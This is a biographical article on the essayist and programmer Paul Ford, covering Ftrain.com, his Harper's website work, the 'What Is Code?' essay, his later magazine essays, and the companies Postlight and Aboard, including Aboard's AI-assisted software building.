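# Paul Ford: web essayist, magazine writer and co-founder of Postlight and Aboard

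## Ftrain.com and Harper's Magazine, 1997 to 2010

Paul Ford (born 1974) is an American essayist and programmer who lives in Brooklyn, New York. He started the personal website Ftrain.com in 1997, published a novel in 2005 and worked as an editor at Harper's Magazine until 2010. In 2015 he wrote "What Is Code?", an explanation of programming that filled an entire issue of Bloomberg Businessweek. He and Rich Ziade co-founded Postlight, a studio that designs and builds websites, apps and data services for clients, and later the software company Aboard. Much of Ford's recent writing is about large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text that produce text or code on request. He writes in particular about coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, in which a language model writes, runs and corrects software over many steps, and about vibe coding, Andrej Karpathy's 2025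 term for making software by describing it to such an agent in plain words.

### Ftrain.com

When Ford began Ftrain, hardly anyone used the word "blog". In his profile on the site, Ford says he named it after the elevated F train. At 22, he would stand on the roof of an apartment building at Smith and 9th Streets in Brooklyn, watch the train go back and forth, and wonder where he would go himself. Ford is the only source for this story, though his age fits the founding date. He filled the site with essays and fiction, some of it under pseudonyms.

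Ford also built the site's content management system, the software that stores its articles and publishes them as pages. He wrote it as a hobby and named it the Ftrain Sitekit. He dated the start of the work to January 2001 and a tidying of the code to July 2003. Ford (2015) explains in *The Ftrain Sitekit* that the system uses XML, a format in which the writer wraps each piece of text in labels that identify it, and XSLT, a language for turning XML documents into something else, such as web pages. He wanted to find out how stories overlap with graphs, in the mathematical sense of items joined by links, so a text could appear in more than one place on the site. According to *Code Features*, the software sorted the same narratives by date for a "most recent" page and also fitted them into longer works with several levels. Ford listed "a steep learning curve, and limited utility" among its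 notable features.

In early 2026, Ford used the old XML database to rebuild Ftrain as an archive of nearly everything he had published. He had begun the project after archiving his late father's papers. In his February 2026 post *It Was Tweets*, Ford explains that his work was scattered over many websites and that he wanted to own it in one place while AI companies were copying the web. Converting a messy 25-year-old database had once been out of the question for one person, but with Claude, Anthropic's language model, it became just another task. The archive holds about 23,000 of his tweets (some 50,000 with replies, which he stores but does not show) and perhaps 10,000 other items. In a New York Times essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Ford estimated that he would once have paid someone $25,000 to do the job.

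Ford had not meant to blog again, but he started typing in the text box of a tool for organising an archive. He also put a traffic counter on the server, which reported 82,522 unique visitors in a week. He did not believe the count and guessed that fewer than a hundred people were reading. He concluded that the rest were mostly bots, some of which downloaded dozens of pages a second until he limited the rate. All of these figures come from Ford's own site.

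### Two early pieces

In July 2002 Ford posted *August 2009* (Ford, 2002), a short story written as a business magazine article from 2009. It looks back on how Google overtook Amazon and eBay through the Semantic Web, a proposal to label web content so that programs can read the relations between things as well as display text.

Ford explains the idea with the example of a guitar sale. Scott Rahin, the seller, puts a file of short statements on the web: he lives in zip code 11231, he has a Martin guitar, and it costs $900. The terms in these statements point to web addresses, and the address for Martin guitars leads to more statements, which Rahin did not have to write. These say that a Martin guitar is an acoustic guitar, an acoustic guitar is a guitar, and a guitar is an instrument. Google's crawler collects and combines all the files, so someone who searches for "guitar" finds Rahin's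 even if he typed only "Martin". A program can establish trust between strangers in the same way, by following a chain of statements. Kara Dobbs states that Rahin is trustworthy, and Citibank states that Dobbs is.

It teaches the technology well enough that a reader could sketch the database on paper. Ford then shows how criminals could use the marketplace he invented. Smugglers publish a catalogue of yacht parts in which "sailcloth" means cocaine and an "engine" is weapons-grade plutonium. The automated marketplace matches buyers with sellers as smoothly as it did for the guitar, because it cannot detect that the labels are false.

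The story was a poor forecast of the technology. Google launched Google Base, its service for structured listings, in 2005. In *Google Base, RDF and the Well-Formed Web*, the programmer Joe Gregorio (2005) pointed out that the service made no use of RDF, the Semantic Web format on which Ford's whole plot depends, and wrote, "Paul was wrong." Ford seriously held a version of the story's view. When the internet theorist Clay Shirky dismissed the Semantic Web as a solution in search of a problem, Ford replied in *A Response to Clay Shirky's "The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview"* that he shared the frustration with its evangelists but still saw much of value in it. He later grew warier, and Willison noted in October 2008 that Ford was warning about the legal risk of building a site around metadata that another company owns.

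The second piece, Ford's *The Passivator*, from the spring of 2004, is both an essay and a tool. The tool is a bookmarklet, a small program saved as a browser bookmark that runs on whatever page is open. Gina Trapani, another writer and programmer, had published one on 20 March that highlighted adverbs, using code from Ford, who had borrowed it from someone else. Ford extended hers in an evening. His version checks a page for 21 strings of letters. Twenty are forms and contractions of "to be", and the other is "go", which Ford considered "often a sign of trouble". It highlights supposed passives in yellow and supposed adverbs in light blue. Writers could run it on their own drafts or on sites such as the New York Times.

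Ford's Passivator cannot reliably identify passives, and linguists said so at once. Language Log's *The Passivator reborn* refers back to a review of 6 April 2004, which objected that the program flags strings of characters without analysing grammar. It flags "The cat was tired", which is not passive, and "family" and "only", which are not adverbs. Ford had put much of this on the page himself, including a long correction from a reader, Rory Ewins, and a warning that the tool was for entertainment only. He conceded the grammatical point but argued that sentences built on "was" are often weak and that writers should look at each one. In his suggested improvement, the cat rubs someone's ankles and mewls, but the rewrite also contains "was ignored", a true passive, which rather supports his critics. The search turns up sentences worth a second look, but the writer still has to judge them.

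### The novel

Ford's novel, *Gary Benchley, Rock Star*, started as a hoax. In *I Am Gary Benchley*, published in the online magazine The Morning News, he describes coming out of the subway in Williamsburg, Brooklyn, one Saturday night into a crowd of hipsters and wondering who they were. He proposed a serial to the magazine's editors, made up of letters from Benchley, a 22-year-old from Albany who moves to New York to start a band. They ran it under Benchley's name and gave him an email address, and hundreds of people wrote to him. A Brooklyn band invited him to join on guitar, and a New York Times editor offered him work and was disappointed to learn that he did not exist.

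Then literary agents began to write to Benchley too. The agency ICM worked out that Ford was the author, and he signed with it as a reward. Plume, a Penguin imprint, bought the book. The serial ran every second Wednesday in instalments of 3,000 words or more, and Ford kept to that pace until he had a draft of about 85,000 words. He also wrote the sale into the plot. In *The Last Waltz*, the final online instalment in The Morning News, Benchley announces that his column is now a novel and looks Plume up on the web to make sure it is not a scam.

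The backstory is Ford's own account, but reviews confirm details of the book. Kirkus Reviews dates the publication of *Gary Benchley, Rock Star* to 1 October 2005 and calls its hero "a 21st-century Candide". Publishers Weekly lists it as a 291-page paperback at $14. The Brooklyn Rail's *Fiction* (2005) placed the book's Williamsburg of about 2004 in a line of American bohemias going back to Thoreau's Concord. Ford admitted to pangs of guilt about the readers who had confided in Benchley. He wrote that he came to see them as partners in the prank and tried to write a book that honoured their faith in the character.

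### Harper's Magazine

Biographies disagree about whether Ford came to Harper's in 2004 or 2005, because he worked for the magazine before joining its staff. He built its new website as an outsider, and the site was online by the first days of December 2003. The 2004 date refers to his writing for Harper's. He joined the staff in February 2005, according to an interview that the writer Alex Wright quoted in 2007. *Paul Ford on The Big Web Show* (Zeldman, 2010) also describes him as an editor there from 2005 to 2010. The February 2005 date fits Ford's remark that he started a job with benefits the day after he turned in the final draft of the novel, although he does not name the employer.

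The 2003 Harper's site put the Ftrain approach to commercial use by organising the magazine by subject. In *News on the Semantic Web*, an August 2002 response to Ford's Google story, Adrian Holovaty had complained that news sites put the day's stories on a home page and then let them sink into an archive where nobody could find them. According to downes.ca's *A New Website for Harper's Magazine* (2004), Ford's software drew a taxonomy, or tree of categories, from the magazine's own text and linked each article to the entries it touched. Ford called the result "an automated remix of the narrative content on the site". The software lifted out pieces of text without changing the editors' wording, sorted them by date and displayed them as an annotated timeline.

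Strader's *&lt;noun&gt; &lt;verb&gt; &lt;adj&gt;* (2004) describes browsing from a page named Connections to Supernatural Beings, then to Gods, and then to a list of dated events, each linked to its source. One entry, for 2 January 2004, records that God told the evangelist Pat Robertson that George W. Bush would win re-election. This works like the guitar example, but Harper's controlled all the labels, so nobody had to agree on them or trust a stranger's. The Google story had skipped over that advantage. In *Taxonomies gone wild*, the journalist Dylan Tweney found Ford's own entry filed under Authors, a part of Human Beings, which was a part of Connections, and wondered if the whole taxonomy was one of Ford's jokes.

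Ford planned to release the code as an open-source content management system, according to *A New Website for Harper's Magazine* (4 December 2003). The Sitekit's description, which Ford dates to August 2015, still puts a release a month or two away. Ford later returned to the timeline idea. His *Unscroll Intro* (March 2026) describes using Claude to revive an abandoned project from about fifteen years earlier that assembles timelines from Wikipedia and other public sources.

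The second relaunch came in April 2007 and was a much larger job. Harper's has published continuously since 1850, and an index to all of it already existed. In the interview that Wright quotes, Ford said the remaining work was to scan the issues and align the scans to the index data. Zeldman puts the archive at 250,000 pages, which looks plausible because it works out at roughly 130 per monthly issue. Ford called the job the hardest thing he had ever done, "much harder than writing a novel". Aligning the scans made the index useful online. An entry for an article from 1881 could now lead to the printed page, and the subject categories could reach back to the first issue.

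Institute for the Future of the Book's *the new harpers.org* describes three rows of links under the title at the top of the home page: sixteen decades, the ten years of the chosen decade, and the twelve months of the chosen year. Readers could reach any issue in three clicks. Topic pages collected material from different dates. The one for South Africa had 67 articles from 1850 to 2007, 44 events, six reviews, two cartoons and a poem, among other things. The Institute could think of no other news site that mixed its archive so freely with its front page, though it found the design perhaps "a little over-freighted". The technology writer John Gruber (2007) explained that Ford's rows of dates mattered because they gave readers a sense of the site's size, which websites normally don't. A person holding a book can feel how long it is and how much remains.

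Most of the archive was open only to subscribers, and by 2010 the system served tens of thousands of them, according to Zeldman. Early that year the publisher, John MacArthur, named the paid website as one reason for his confidence in the magazine's future. Kellogg's *About Harper's Magazine's paywall* (2010) reprinted his remarks from the New York Times. MacArthur had an interest in promoting the site, but outsiders also praised it. The Awl's *Lifetime Employee Roger Hodge Leaves Harper's* called the web overhaul "extremely forward-thinking". Harper's had abruptly fired Hodge, its editor, in January 2010. According to Ford, Hodge had learned some XML in order to work on the site.

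Ford left in March. Adweek's *Two Editors Have Left Harper's*, citing a New York Times report, says he left in the same week as Jennifer Szalai, a senior editor who had been at the magazine for about ten years. Reports at the time differ on whether Ford was an associate editor, an associate web editor or the web editor. He gave his reasons in an exit interview with The Awl, which Adweek excerpted. Harper's had offered him the chance to edit pieces for the magazine, and he had expected to want it. He edited a little for print and a lot for the web, and thought he was competent but not a star. He said he might have become "a respected editor instead of a huge nerd", but editing could not compare with building small websites and working out what was wrong with the comments. In the passage Adweek printed, he did not blame the turmoil over Hodge, and the timing alone does not show that he left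 because of it.

He stayed connected to the magazine for a while as a contributing editor, according to a note on Ftrain. By October 2010, Zeldman reports, Ford was a freelance writer and programmer. He had helped the media strategy firm Activate launch Gourmet Live, an iPad version of Gourmet magazine, and had co-founded Popsicle Weasel, a small company for single-purpose websites.

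## Magazine essays on software and the technology industry

Ford worked in the software industry and wrote about it for magazines as a freelancer. His readers were mostly outsiders, and he often wrote about things they rarely saw: what software costs, how the institutions around it behave, and what programmers do all day. He also had a commercial interest in the subject from 2015, when he co-founded the software studio Postlight.

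### Facebook and the Epiphanator

"Facebook and the Epiphanator: An End to Endings?", from July 2011, is about the press. Ford told Brooke Gladstone on the radio programme On the Media that the Epiphanator was "the great clanking machine" in New York that produces stories. He meant the media industry, which specialises in endings. The Awl's *Facebook as a Threat to Storytelling* quotes some of his examples: a magazine article that closes with a general in Afghanistan whose remark ties everything together, and a news report that closes with the secretary of state getting back onto a helicopter. People who check Facebook or Twitter from moment to moment instead get a stream that never concludes.

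The Awl asked whether writers such as Malcolm Gladwell and Zadie Smith disliked social media simply because they loved narrative. Ford wrote that "no one joined Facebook in the hope of destroying the publishing industry," a line that Thakkar's *Facebook Stages of Grief* repeats to reassure other writers. Gladstone objected that people think of their own lives as stories anyway. If she is right, readers will keep wanting endings, and Facebook threatens the media's income more than its product.

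In 2014 Ford started tilde.club, a single shared server where members kept simple home pages, as an experiment in small web communities.

### "What Is Code?"

Ford's best-known essay began when Josh Tyrangiel, the editor of Bloomberg Businessweek, asked him to explain code to readers, including Bloomberg's own staff. According to Vice's *What Is 'What Is Code?'*, Ford outlined the piece as a list of frequently asked questions and then removed the questions. Accounts of the early drafts differ. In WNYC Studios' *Behind the Code Curtain*, Gladstone says Ford handed in 6,000 words, expecting cuts, but the editors asked for more. HuffPost's *Behind The Scenes Of Bloomberg Businessweek's Epic Explanation Of Code* puts the first draft, from July 2014, at almost 10,000 words. The final version had about 38,000. Ford hid under a blanket when the magazine told him the essay would fill a whole issue.

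Bloomberg put the essay online on 11 June 2015 and printed it as a double issue dated 15–28 June. Most reports give its length as 72 pages. The Making of Software's *The Code Issue* (2025) gives 122, perhaps by counting the whole magazine.

Ford told Gladstone that he wrote the essay for "the person who is code adjacent". He casts the reader as a vice president of a large company who has to oversee an expensive rebuild of its website, especially the back end, which visitors never see. The company has reached the limits of WordPress, a widely used content management system, and the vice president depends on a man in a taupe blazer who understands the alternatives. Ford opens and closes the essay with this story and returns to it often, so technical topics tend to turn into questions about money or people. Post Status' *What is code?* notes that Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of WordPress, objected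 on his blog to the choice of WordPress as the software the company had outgrown.

Ford starts by showing that code runs in cash machines, lifts and cable boxes as well as on the web. He then explains how a computer works. As Rosoff summarises it in *What I learned by reading Businessweek's incredible 38,000-word article on code*, a computer takes a pair of numbers, performs a calculation and uses the result as an instruction for the next one, billions of times a second. Ford calls a computer "a clock with benefits". Next he explains that an algorithm is a set of instructions for solving a specific problem, and that a compiler is a program that turns what a programmer types into instructions for a particular computer. He then covers programming languages, their histories and their partisans. He compares C, which gives a programmer direct control of the hardware, to Latin among Renaissance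 scholars, and PHP code to "the poetry you wrote freshman year of college". Later he covers testing and version control, and he ends by asking whether the reader should learn to code.

Ford also writes at length about programmers. He argues that they are often angry because they are often scared, since a new language can make their skills suspect within 18 months. On the shortage of women, he points out that women perform surgery, run companies and sit on the Supreme Court, so they can presumably write JavaScript. "The problem with women in technology isn't the women," he concludes. He also recalls a meeting where someone asked how long a repair would take. A longtime employee said three months and a newcomer used to cloud services said three minutes, and Ford says both were correct.

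His advice on choosing a language shows how he teaches. Suppose 5 million people each visit a website five times a month. Should the company build it in Python, which is slower, in Go, which is fast, or in Node.js, which is somewhere in between? Ford does the sum. The site has to produce 25 million pages a month. If each took a minute and the computer made one at a time, a month's worth would take 48 years. One second each would still be too slow, because a month has only 2.6 million seconds. Dividing 25 million by 2.6 million gives a little under ten, so the site must serve about ten pages a second. That takes planning and probably more than one computer, but any of the languages can do it. (Ten is an average, and a careful engineer would plan for busy hours at several times that rate, but the conclusion would probably hold.)

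Ford then compares sites with different amounts of traffic. A site that serves a few hundred thousand pages a month has so much time to spare that its builders can be "pretty sloppy". A site where thousands of people chat live at once is much harder to build, and Google designed Go for that kind of problem. Node.js, Clojure or Java would also work, and so would PHP if necessary. Since nearly any tool can do nearly any job, speed rarely decides the choice. The manager has to ask what kind of team the company has and which tools will make people productive enough to stay. Ford writes that most companies can't manage this, so they choose Java or PHP, knowing they can replace the programmers who leave.

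### The web version

Two editors, two developers and a designer worked on the online edition for its last month. They built working models of what Ford describes. Readers can send signals through the gates of a simulated circuit, see what happens inside a computer when they press a key, and judge which of two pieces of code is sound. A blue cartoon robot guides them down the page and scolds them if they scroll too fast. The page times readers and gives them a certificate with their photograph at the end. Rosoff took 82 minutes, a rate of more than 460 words a minute.

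The team dropped some bolder ideas. According to HuffPost, they considered making readers solve coding challenges to continue, but decided that this would put off too many people. Toph Tucker, one of the developers, told Vice that he had liked the idea of an article people would read by debugging it. Readers ended up doing something close to that when Bloomberg published the text and the code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and revise software, and they sent in corrections to both.

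### The reception

Roush (2015), in *Bloomberg Businessweek's code issue was a massive hit*, reported in July that the issue had sold more copies than any other Businessweek had published that year. Online, the essay had drawn more traffic in three weeks than any other article since Bloomberg launched its business site. According to the company's own awards entry, in the Online Journalism Awards' *What Is Code?*, it was the second most-read story on Bloomberg.com by the end of the year. Downes (2015), in *What is Code?*, said he had already known pretty much everything in the essay and called it "dead-on accurate". In February 2016 Businessweek won the National Magazine Award for a single-topic issue, under the title "Code: An Essay". ASME's *Ellie Awards 2016 Winners Announced* (2016) lists National Geographic's climate issue among the other finalists.

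Will Oremus was less convinced. In Slate's *Bloomberg Businessweek's 38,000-Word Piece on Code* (2015), he praised the prose but predicted that people would remember the essay more for its length than for its ideas. He argued that code is like riding a bicycle, because people can read everything about it and still not understand it until they try. He found the most illuminating part to be a small window near the end of the web version where readers could write a few lines themselves, though free tutorials offered the same thing without the wait.

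Oremus is probably right about a reader who simply wonders what a program is, but Ford had a different aim. Tyrangiel told HuffPost that the project was "much less about 'learning to code' than seeing how characters interact", and Ford said he had conceived the whole article as a service to help people understand and manage their surroundings. An afternoon with a tutorial will teach a vice president to write a loop, but it won't explain why one of the engineers they are paying says three months and another says three minutes. Oremus partly concedes this, since he tells anyone in that position to read the whole piece. The Making of Software still recommended it in 2025 to people who commission software.

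His complaint is stronger against the way the essay was presented. Tyrangiel's introduction told the general public that "ignorance is no longer acceptable", and Ford never quite answers the question in the title. Gizmodo's *I Read This Mammoth Essay on Code* points out that he "writes around the question". Readers also don't have to choose between the essay and a tutorial. The Economist's *Code to joy* is by a journalist who admired the essay, decided to learn programming and asked Ford which language to pick.

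Ford's skepticism about programming in plain English has dated. He wrote that people had spent decades trying to let non-programmers program that way and that "nothing yet has done away with developers". He told Gladstone that the dream of telling a computer what to do and having it do exactly that never quite comes true. In March 2026, he wrote in *Unscroll Intro* that he sometimes gave Claude programming tasks during bike rides.

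### Bitcoin and "Why I (Still) Love Tech"

Ford returned to Businessweek in March 2018 with "Bitcoin Is Ridiculous. Blockchain Is Dangerous". Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. It runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions copied across many computers. "That all of this adds up to money is ridiculous," Ford wrote, in a line that *Cryptocurrency Versus Rationale Thought* (Handelman, 2018) quotes. But he liked some of the underlying technology. Digital files are normally easy to copy, and a blockchain can mark one as the first of its kind, which might be useful for art, patents or stock photographs. He complained that Bitcoin had turned "a few genuinely joyous ideas" into finance.

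Ford predicted that the current wave of coins would subside, because the system was slow and inefficient and rested more on ideology than on value. He thought nobody should need as much power as an aluminium smelter uses to make new money. The danger in his title came from what people would build next. Developers would soon be able to make anonymous, decentralised tools that might be hard to get rid of, and these would arrive "well ahead of the ethics we need to make sense of them". Nielsen (2018) highlighted this warning in *Bitcoin Is Ridiculous. Blockchain Is Dangerous by Paul Ford via Bloomberg*. Ford had imagined an example of this in 2002, when he included smugglers in his fictional Google marketplace.

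In *Paul Ford on Bitcoin* (2018), a blogger who otherwise enjoyed the piece disagreed, writing that making a decentralised currency out of algorithms was an amazing achievement and that it was far too early to judge its effects. Bitcoin has outlasted the wave that Ford expected to ebb, but his objection to its electricity use has held up better.

In 2019 Ford, by then chief executive of Postlight, applied the same worry to his own profession in a Wired cover story, "Why I (Still) Love Tech: In Defense of a Difficult Industry". He begins with the industry's growth, asking readers to imagine being a fan of the band Swervedriver in the mid-1990s and hearing in 2019 that it accounts for 10 percent of global economic growth (quoted in Willison, 2019). The Amiga computers and chat rooms that he and his friends had loved were now part of something enormous. He was proud and ashamed of it about equally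 often, and called himself "proudshamed" (Daring Fireball's *Linked List*, 2019).

Part of the shame concerns his generation's failed hope that billions of people online would organise themselves in their own interest, which Ford now called "optimistic". In Ford (2019), *The Most Powerful Words in Tech are "It Depends"*, he summed up the ethical argument by saying that people in technology were still fighting the battles of 1997, although they were now in charge.

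The essay's most uncomfortable passage is about hiring. Ford keeps meeting people who have paid for a coding boot camp, done all the exercises and still can't get a job. He gives them his card. He also admits that the industry turns them down because they don't sound confident, can't balance a binary tree on a whiteboard, or don't get excited about the right obscure bug. People like him run the industry, and they were lucky enough to learn its etiquette early. Pixel Envy's *Why I (Still) Love Tech*, which reprints the passage, argues that Wired's readers could change this.

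What he still loves is harder to identify. He likes making and selling digital things. He writes that "software has eaten the world, and yet the world remains," and he can see the industry's work in the second-hand bikes that neighbours gave his children. Millions of lines of logistics code brought the handlebars and brakes together, and the two kids then rode the bikes in circles in a supermarket car park.

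A man Ford respected, with decades in the industry, wrote to ask where the vision was. Ford said the man was right. He answered that the best technologists say "it depends", listen, build something quickly and watch what happens. This resembles the advice he gave the vice president in 2015, and it works better for a website than for an industry's ethics. Ford split his fee for the essay among four charities, several of which teach technical skills to people the industry tends to leave out.

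### The book that did not appear

Ford also planned a book about the web, *The Secret Lives of Web Pages*, to explain everything that happens when a page loads in a browser. Booksellers give different publication dates for it. BiggerBooks dates the hardback to September 2017 and calls it "a hard-to-find title". Angus & Robertson lists the same ISBN under May 2021, and other listings range from 2016 to 2025. Booksellers often create such entries from a publisher's advance notice, so they don't prove that the book was ever printed.

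*The Secret Lives of Web Pages* almost certainly never appeared. In *Unscroll Intro*, Ford recalls deciding that he could finish "my book about the web" only if he first wrote a content management system that organised everything in timelines. He finished neither the book nor the system. He doesn't give the book's title, but the description fits.

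## Postlight and Aboard, the two companies founded with Rich Ziade

Ford and Ziade founded Postlight in New York in 2015. Its designers, engineers and product managers built software for other companies. Their second company, Aboard, started with a tool for saving links and has changed direction several times. It now builds custom software for organisations, much as Postlight did, but uses language models for part of the planning.

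### How Postlight made its money

In *Paul Ford*, a 2019 interview with the website Uses This, Ford describes Postlight, where he was then chief executive, as a "close-to-60 person" firm that made web applications, mobile apps and APIs, which let one program get data from another. Part of the team worked in Beirut. Ford wrote that "Slack is our company, in a way," because so much of the firm's daily activity went through the messaging service.

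Clients paid mostly for people's time. In an essay that Willison quotes, Ford says he would once have charged $350,000 to clean up a large data set and put it online. At 2021 prices, that would have covered a product manager, a designer and two engineers, one of them senior, for four to six months, plus maintenance.

Much of Ford's job was selling. He spent hours every week, usually starting on Sunday night, moving virtual cards around in Pipedrive, a program for tracking clients and potential clients. When the firm won a contract, an animated athlete crossed his screen. He sent ready-made replies to many of the people who wrote to him, and some had to fill out a form to show that they were serious about their product. If a potential client sent a long email, he might turn it into a PDF with very wide margins, write notes on it by hand and send it back so that the client would see the handwriting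 and know he was listening.

He also had to keep projects from growing. Ford told Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, that he used to train engineers to say no. Otherwise clients kept asking for things until the project could not ship, and then they phoned him on a Saturday to yell. In the same conversation, published in late 2025 as *Anthropic's Newest Model Blew This Founder's Mind*, Ford quotes Ziade's maxim that "there's no bad news 90 days out." Ford explains that clients will usually help solve a problem if they hear about it three months ahead, but panic if they hear about it three days before the deadline.

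Ford calls himself good at big thoughts but "often terrible at delivery", and says he needs to work with someone who is good at delivery. Ftrain describes Ziade's work at the agency as largely listening to clients, restating what they needed, and outlining a solution and a way to build it. Late in 2024 Ford suggested on their podcast that AI could now do at least part of that job.

No sales technique could win some customers. Ford remembers a federal office in the Obama years, probably when he was at Postlight, that wanted a glorified feed reader. It offered $20,000 if the firm could take a credit card. Ford thought the job was worth about $50,000 but agreed. A week later the office called to say it would give the Navy $2 million instead.

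Postlight also built things for itself, including Dash, a Slack tool that helps people make decisions. Ford admitted that software firms throw away most of what they build, but said that his own staff used Dash all the time. He and Ziade also hosted *Track Changes*, a podcast about technology, and have kept podcasting under other names. *Reqless*, which they started in 2024, was about software in the age of AI, as is the *Aboard Podcast*. In a May 2026 episode, they talked to the writer Craig Mod, who had used Claude to build his own version of the accounting program Quicken because his taxes were complicated.

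### The sale to NTT DATA

Postlight had grown by at least two-thirds by the time NTT Data acquired it in 2022. Rosenverse's speaker biography *Paul Ford* describes it as a 100-person firm. ChannelE2E's *NTT Data Acquires Digital Strategy Consulting Firm Postlight* (2022) counted 131 employees on LinkedIn, but people do not always update their profiles when they leave a job, so the lower figure may be closer to the actual number of employees. Postlight's LinkedIn page listed Time Inc., Vice Media, Goldman Sachs and Insight Catastrophe Group among its clients. Consulting.us' *NTT Data buys digital consultancy Postlight* (2022) also lists Bloomberg, which published Ford's essay on code.

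Ford had stepped down as chief executive by then. Gina Trapani held the post, and Chris LoSacco was president. Ford had known Trapani's work since at least 2004, when he extended her adverb highlighter into the Passivator. On 1 June NTT DATA (2022), the Texas-based arm of a Japanese IT group, announced a signed agreement to buy Postlight. The announcement quotes Trapani and LoSacco but does not mention either founder. It also omits the price, so what Ford and Ziade made from the sale is not public.

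The deal closed within days. On 9 June NTT DATA said that the firm would continue as "Postlight, an NTT DATA company". Postlight was NTT DATA's third such purchase in about a year, after Nexient in June 2021 and Vectorform in March 2022. In CRN's *NTT Data To Boost Digital Design, Engineering With Planned Postlight Buy* (2022), Eric Clark, NTT DATA's chief digital and strategy officer, said that Nexient was strong in engineering, while Postlight and Vectorform concentrated on design.

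### Aboard's first product

Aboard dates from 2022 at the latest, because the founders were describing its product in public that year. Ziade became chief executive and Ford president. In 2022 they seemed to be making "web-based groupware", software for teams to work in together, but nine months later they came back with something that looked like social bookmarking. In *Ducks & Decks*, a July 2023 newsletter, Ford concedes that people had a fair complaint about this. He says he and Ziade had not set out to change products. They were building a system for managing data with web technology, and had started to wonder why most such systems run on the web but do not work with it.

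The product turned links, documents, contacts and other information into cards. Users could group cards into stacks, which work like folders, and keep everything for a project on a board. In *Cardsorters*, a podcast episode sponsored by Aboard, Ford and Ziade (2023) said they had in mind both people who drop links into a conversation and move on, and people who want to put everything in order. Aboard was meant to let the two groups share a board. The following April, the technology site The Verge described the early product as "Trello meets Pinterest meets that spreadsheet full of links" in *The Aboard app is a totally different take*.

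Most of this timeline comes from the company newsletters listed on Ftrain. A test version of Aboard was running by May 2023, and the public launch seems to have come at the end of August. In early September, Ford reported that Aboard had grown from hundreds of users to thousands. New features followed almost weekly that autumn, including special cards for hotels and a tool for clearing out open browser tabs.

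### The turn to AI

In April 2024 Aboard added a feature called Board Builder. Ziade demonstrated it to a reporter from The Verge. When he clicked a button, Board Builder created a database named "Movie Night", with columns for year, title and genre, and filled it with well-known films. In *Aboard Is Brighter, Shinier, AI-Powered, and Much More Useful*, Ford writes that the feature was aimed at onboarding, when new users have to work out what to do with a program. He argues that almost everyone has data to manage, but few people want to decide how to structure it.

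Some users had liked the app as it was. The blogger behind Starlight Underground (2024) counted Aboard among their favourite apps and was now "deeply worried about its future", quoting the founders' plan to use AI to generate software instead of answering questions.

The blogger was right. Six months later, in *Introducing Aboard Climate (Beta)*, Ford wrote that the company had been in "a figure-things-out mode" and was now a "software acceleration platform for organizations". He said it would build complex software in minutes and then adjust it with the customer, for much less than business software usually costs. He called this "a return to form". Aboard had changed from a tool for people planning holidays into a service for businesses, charities and community groups, and its founders were again doing work they knew.

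### From prompt to finished software

Aboard released a new version of the service in June 2025, and Ford walks through it in *How Aboard Works*. His example is a business with a pumpkin patch, an apple orchard, hayrides and $5.4 million in annual revenue. He typed a paragraph saying he needed to schedule hayrides and large picking groups, manage employees through the seasons and keep a supply of new seasonal workers. About five minutes later he had an application named Harvest Manager, filled with sample data.

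The customer first answers questions from a language model. During the conversation, small AI agents gradually build an outline of the application, called the Blueprint, in a notation that Aboard designed for both people and AI systems to read and edit. A compiler then translates the Blueprint into a working web application, using components written by human engineers. Aboard runs the application on a cloud server and sends the customer a private link. The language model can still get the customer's requirements wrong, but it has little opportunity to put a bug in the code because the compiler produces the application.

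A customer who wants to go further talks to a solution engineer. Ford describes this as a new job that combines product management, consulting and building software. The engineer finds out what the customer needs, in person if the needs are complicated, and then changes the Blueprint with AI or by hand, whichever is faster. Dull details that can be left out of a demonstration are also settled at this stage, such as who may log in, what each person may see, which business rules apply and how to move the old data across. The customer can watch the prototype change throughout. Aboard brings in other engineers and designers for specialised work, and after delivery it keeps answering questions and updating the software. Ford says there are no large up-front costs.

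He invited readers to try the five-minute version on the company's website, so anyone could judge that part. The company is the only source for its account of the weeks that follow and for its claim that the whole job takes a fraction of the usual time and money.

Ford told Shipper that the purpose was to put "guardrails around the chaos of vibe coding, because it doesn't finish things". A coding agent could quickly produce something impressive but leave many loose ends that took a long time to finish. In 2025, Fast Company Middle East compared vibe coding to asking a robot architect for a summer house and watching it pour concrete for a pool that nobody may have wanted. Aboard made the AI plan the software before building it. The article noted that Amazon's coding tool Kiro worked similarly, and quoted Ziade as saying "you can't freestyle large-scale software." In August 2025, Ford proudly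 reprinted his own quote from the article, "We do not let AI near the code."

That selling point was weaker by December than it had been in August. Ford told Shipper that Claude Code had changed abruptly in the previous two weeks. It now kept checking and improving its own output, which was much of what Aboard's guardrails were for. An October issue of the newsletter had already warned that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving to compete with the companies that built on their models. Ford also changed how he described Aboard. In June he had written that it "is not a vibecoding tool", but at the end of the interview he told listeners to think of it as a "super pro" vibe coding platform, with people who help you build.

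Ford still thought organisations would pay for predictability. He argued that a business that holds medical records needs to know that its software will behave the same way today as it did yesterday. Shipper doubted that this was the best way to use AI, and expected small companies that accepted its unpredictability to get more out of it. Ford has a related argument with Ziade. Ford tends to think AI will overturn the industry at once, and Ziade reminds him how slowly bureaucracies move. If Ziade is right, Aboard has more time, because large organisations will still need someone to guide them through the change.

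The solution engineer is the hardest part of Aboard's service for a better coding agent to replace. One solution engineer does for a client roughly what a small Postlight team used to do. The podcast Design Better called Aboard a "software agency" in 2026.

It is hard to tell how well the agency is doing. Ford told Shipper that Aboard had an office, a great team and clients, and that he was hearing from and working with children's health charities, scientists and climate groups. He named none of them and gave no figures for staff, revenue or investment. Aboard itself reported the growth from hundreds of users to thousands in 2023, which was for a product it has since moved away from.

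### Tiny Little Office

In autumn 2026 Ford and Aboard released Tiny Little Office, a much smaller piece of software. It is a set of ten browser-based tools, including a word processor, a spreadsheet, a presentation builder, a drawing tool and a trip planner. It stores the whole document in the link, as Willison explains, and has no accounts or database of documents.

Tiny Little Office can do this because it stores the document in the fragment, the part of a web address after the # sign. Most sites use the fragment to jump to a heading, and browsers do not send it to the website's server.

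A slide presentation, for instance, begins as plain text in a variant of Markdown, a simple notation for formatting, with a line of three dashes between slides. The app compresses this text with DEFLATE, the method commonly used in zip files, which replaces a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier appearance. Short documents contain little repetition, so the app can also use a preset dictionary, a list of strings it already holds, which the compressed text can refer to from the first word. The app then encodes the result as characters that can go in a link and prefixes these with the format version, the name of the tool that should open the document and a letter for the compression type. When someone opens the link, the browser loads the app, which reads the fragment and reverses the steps.

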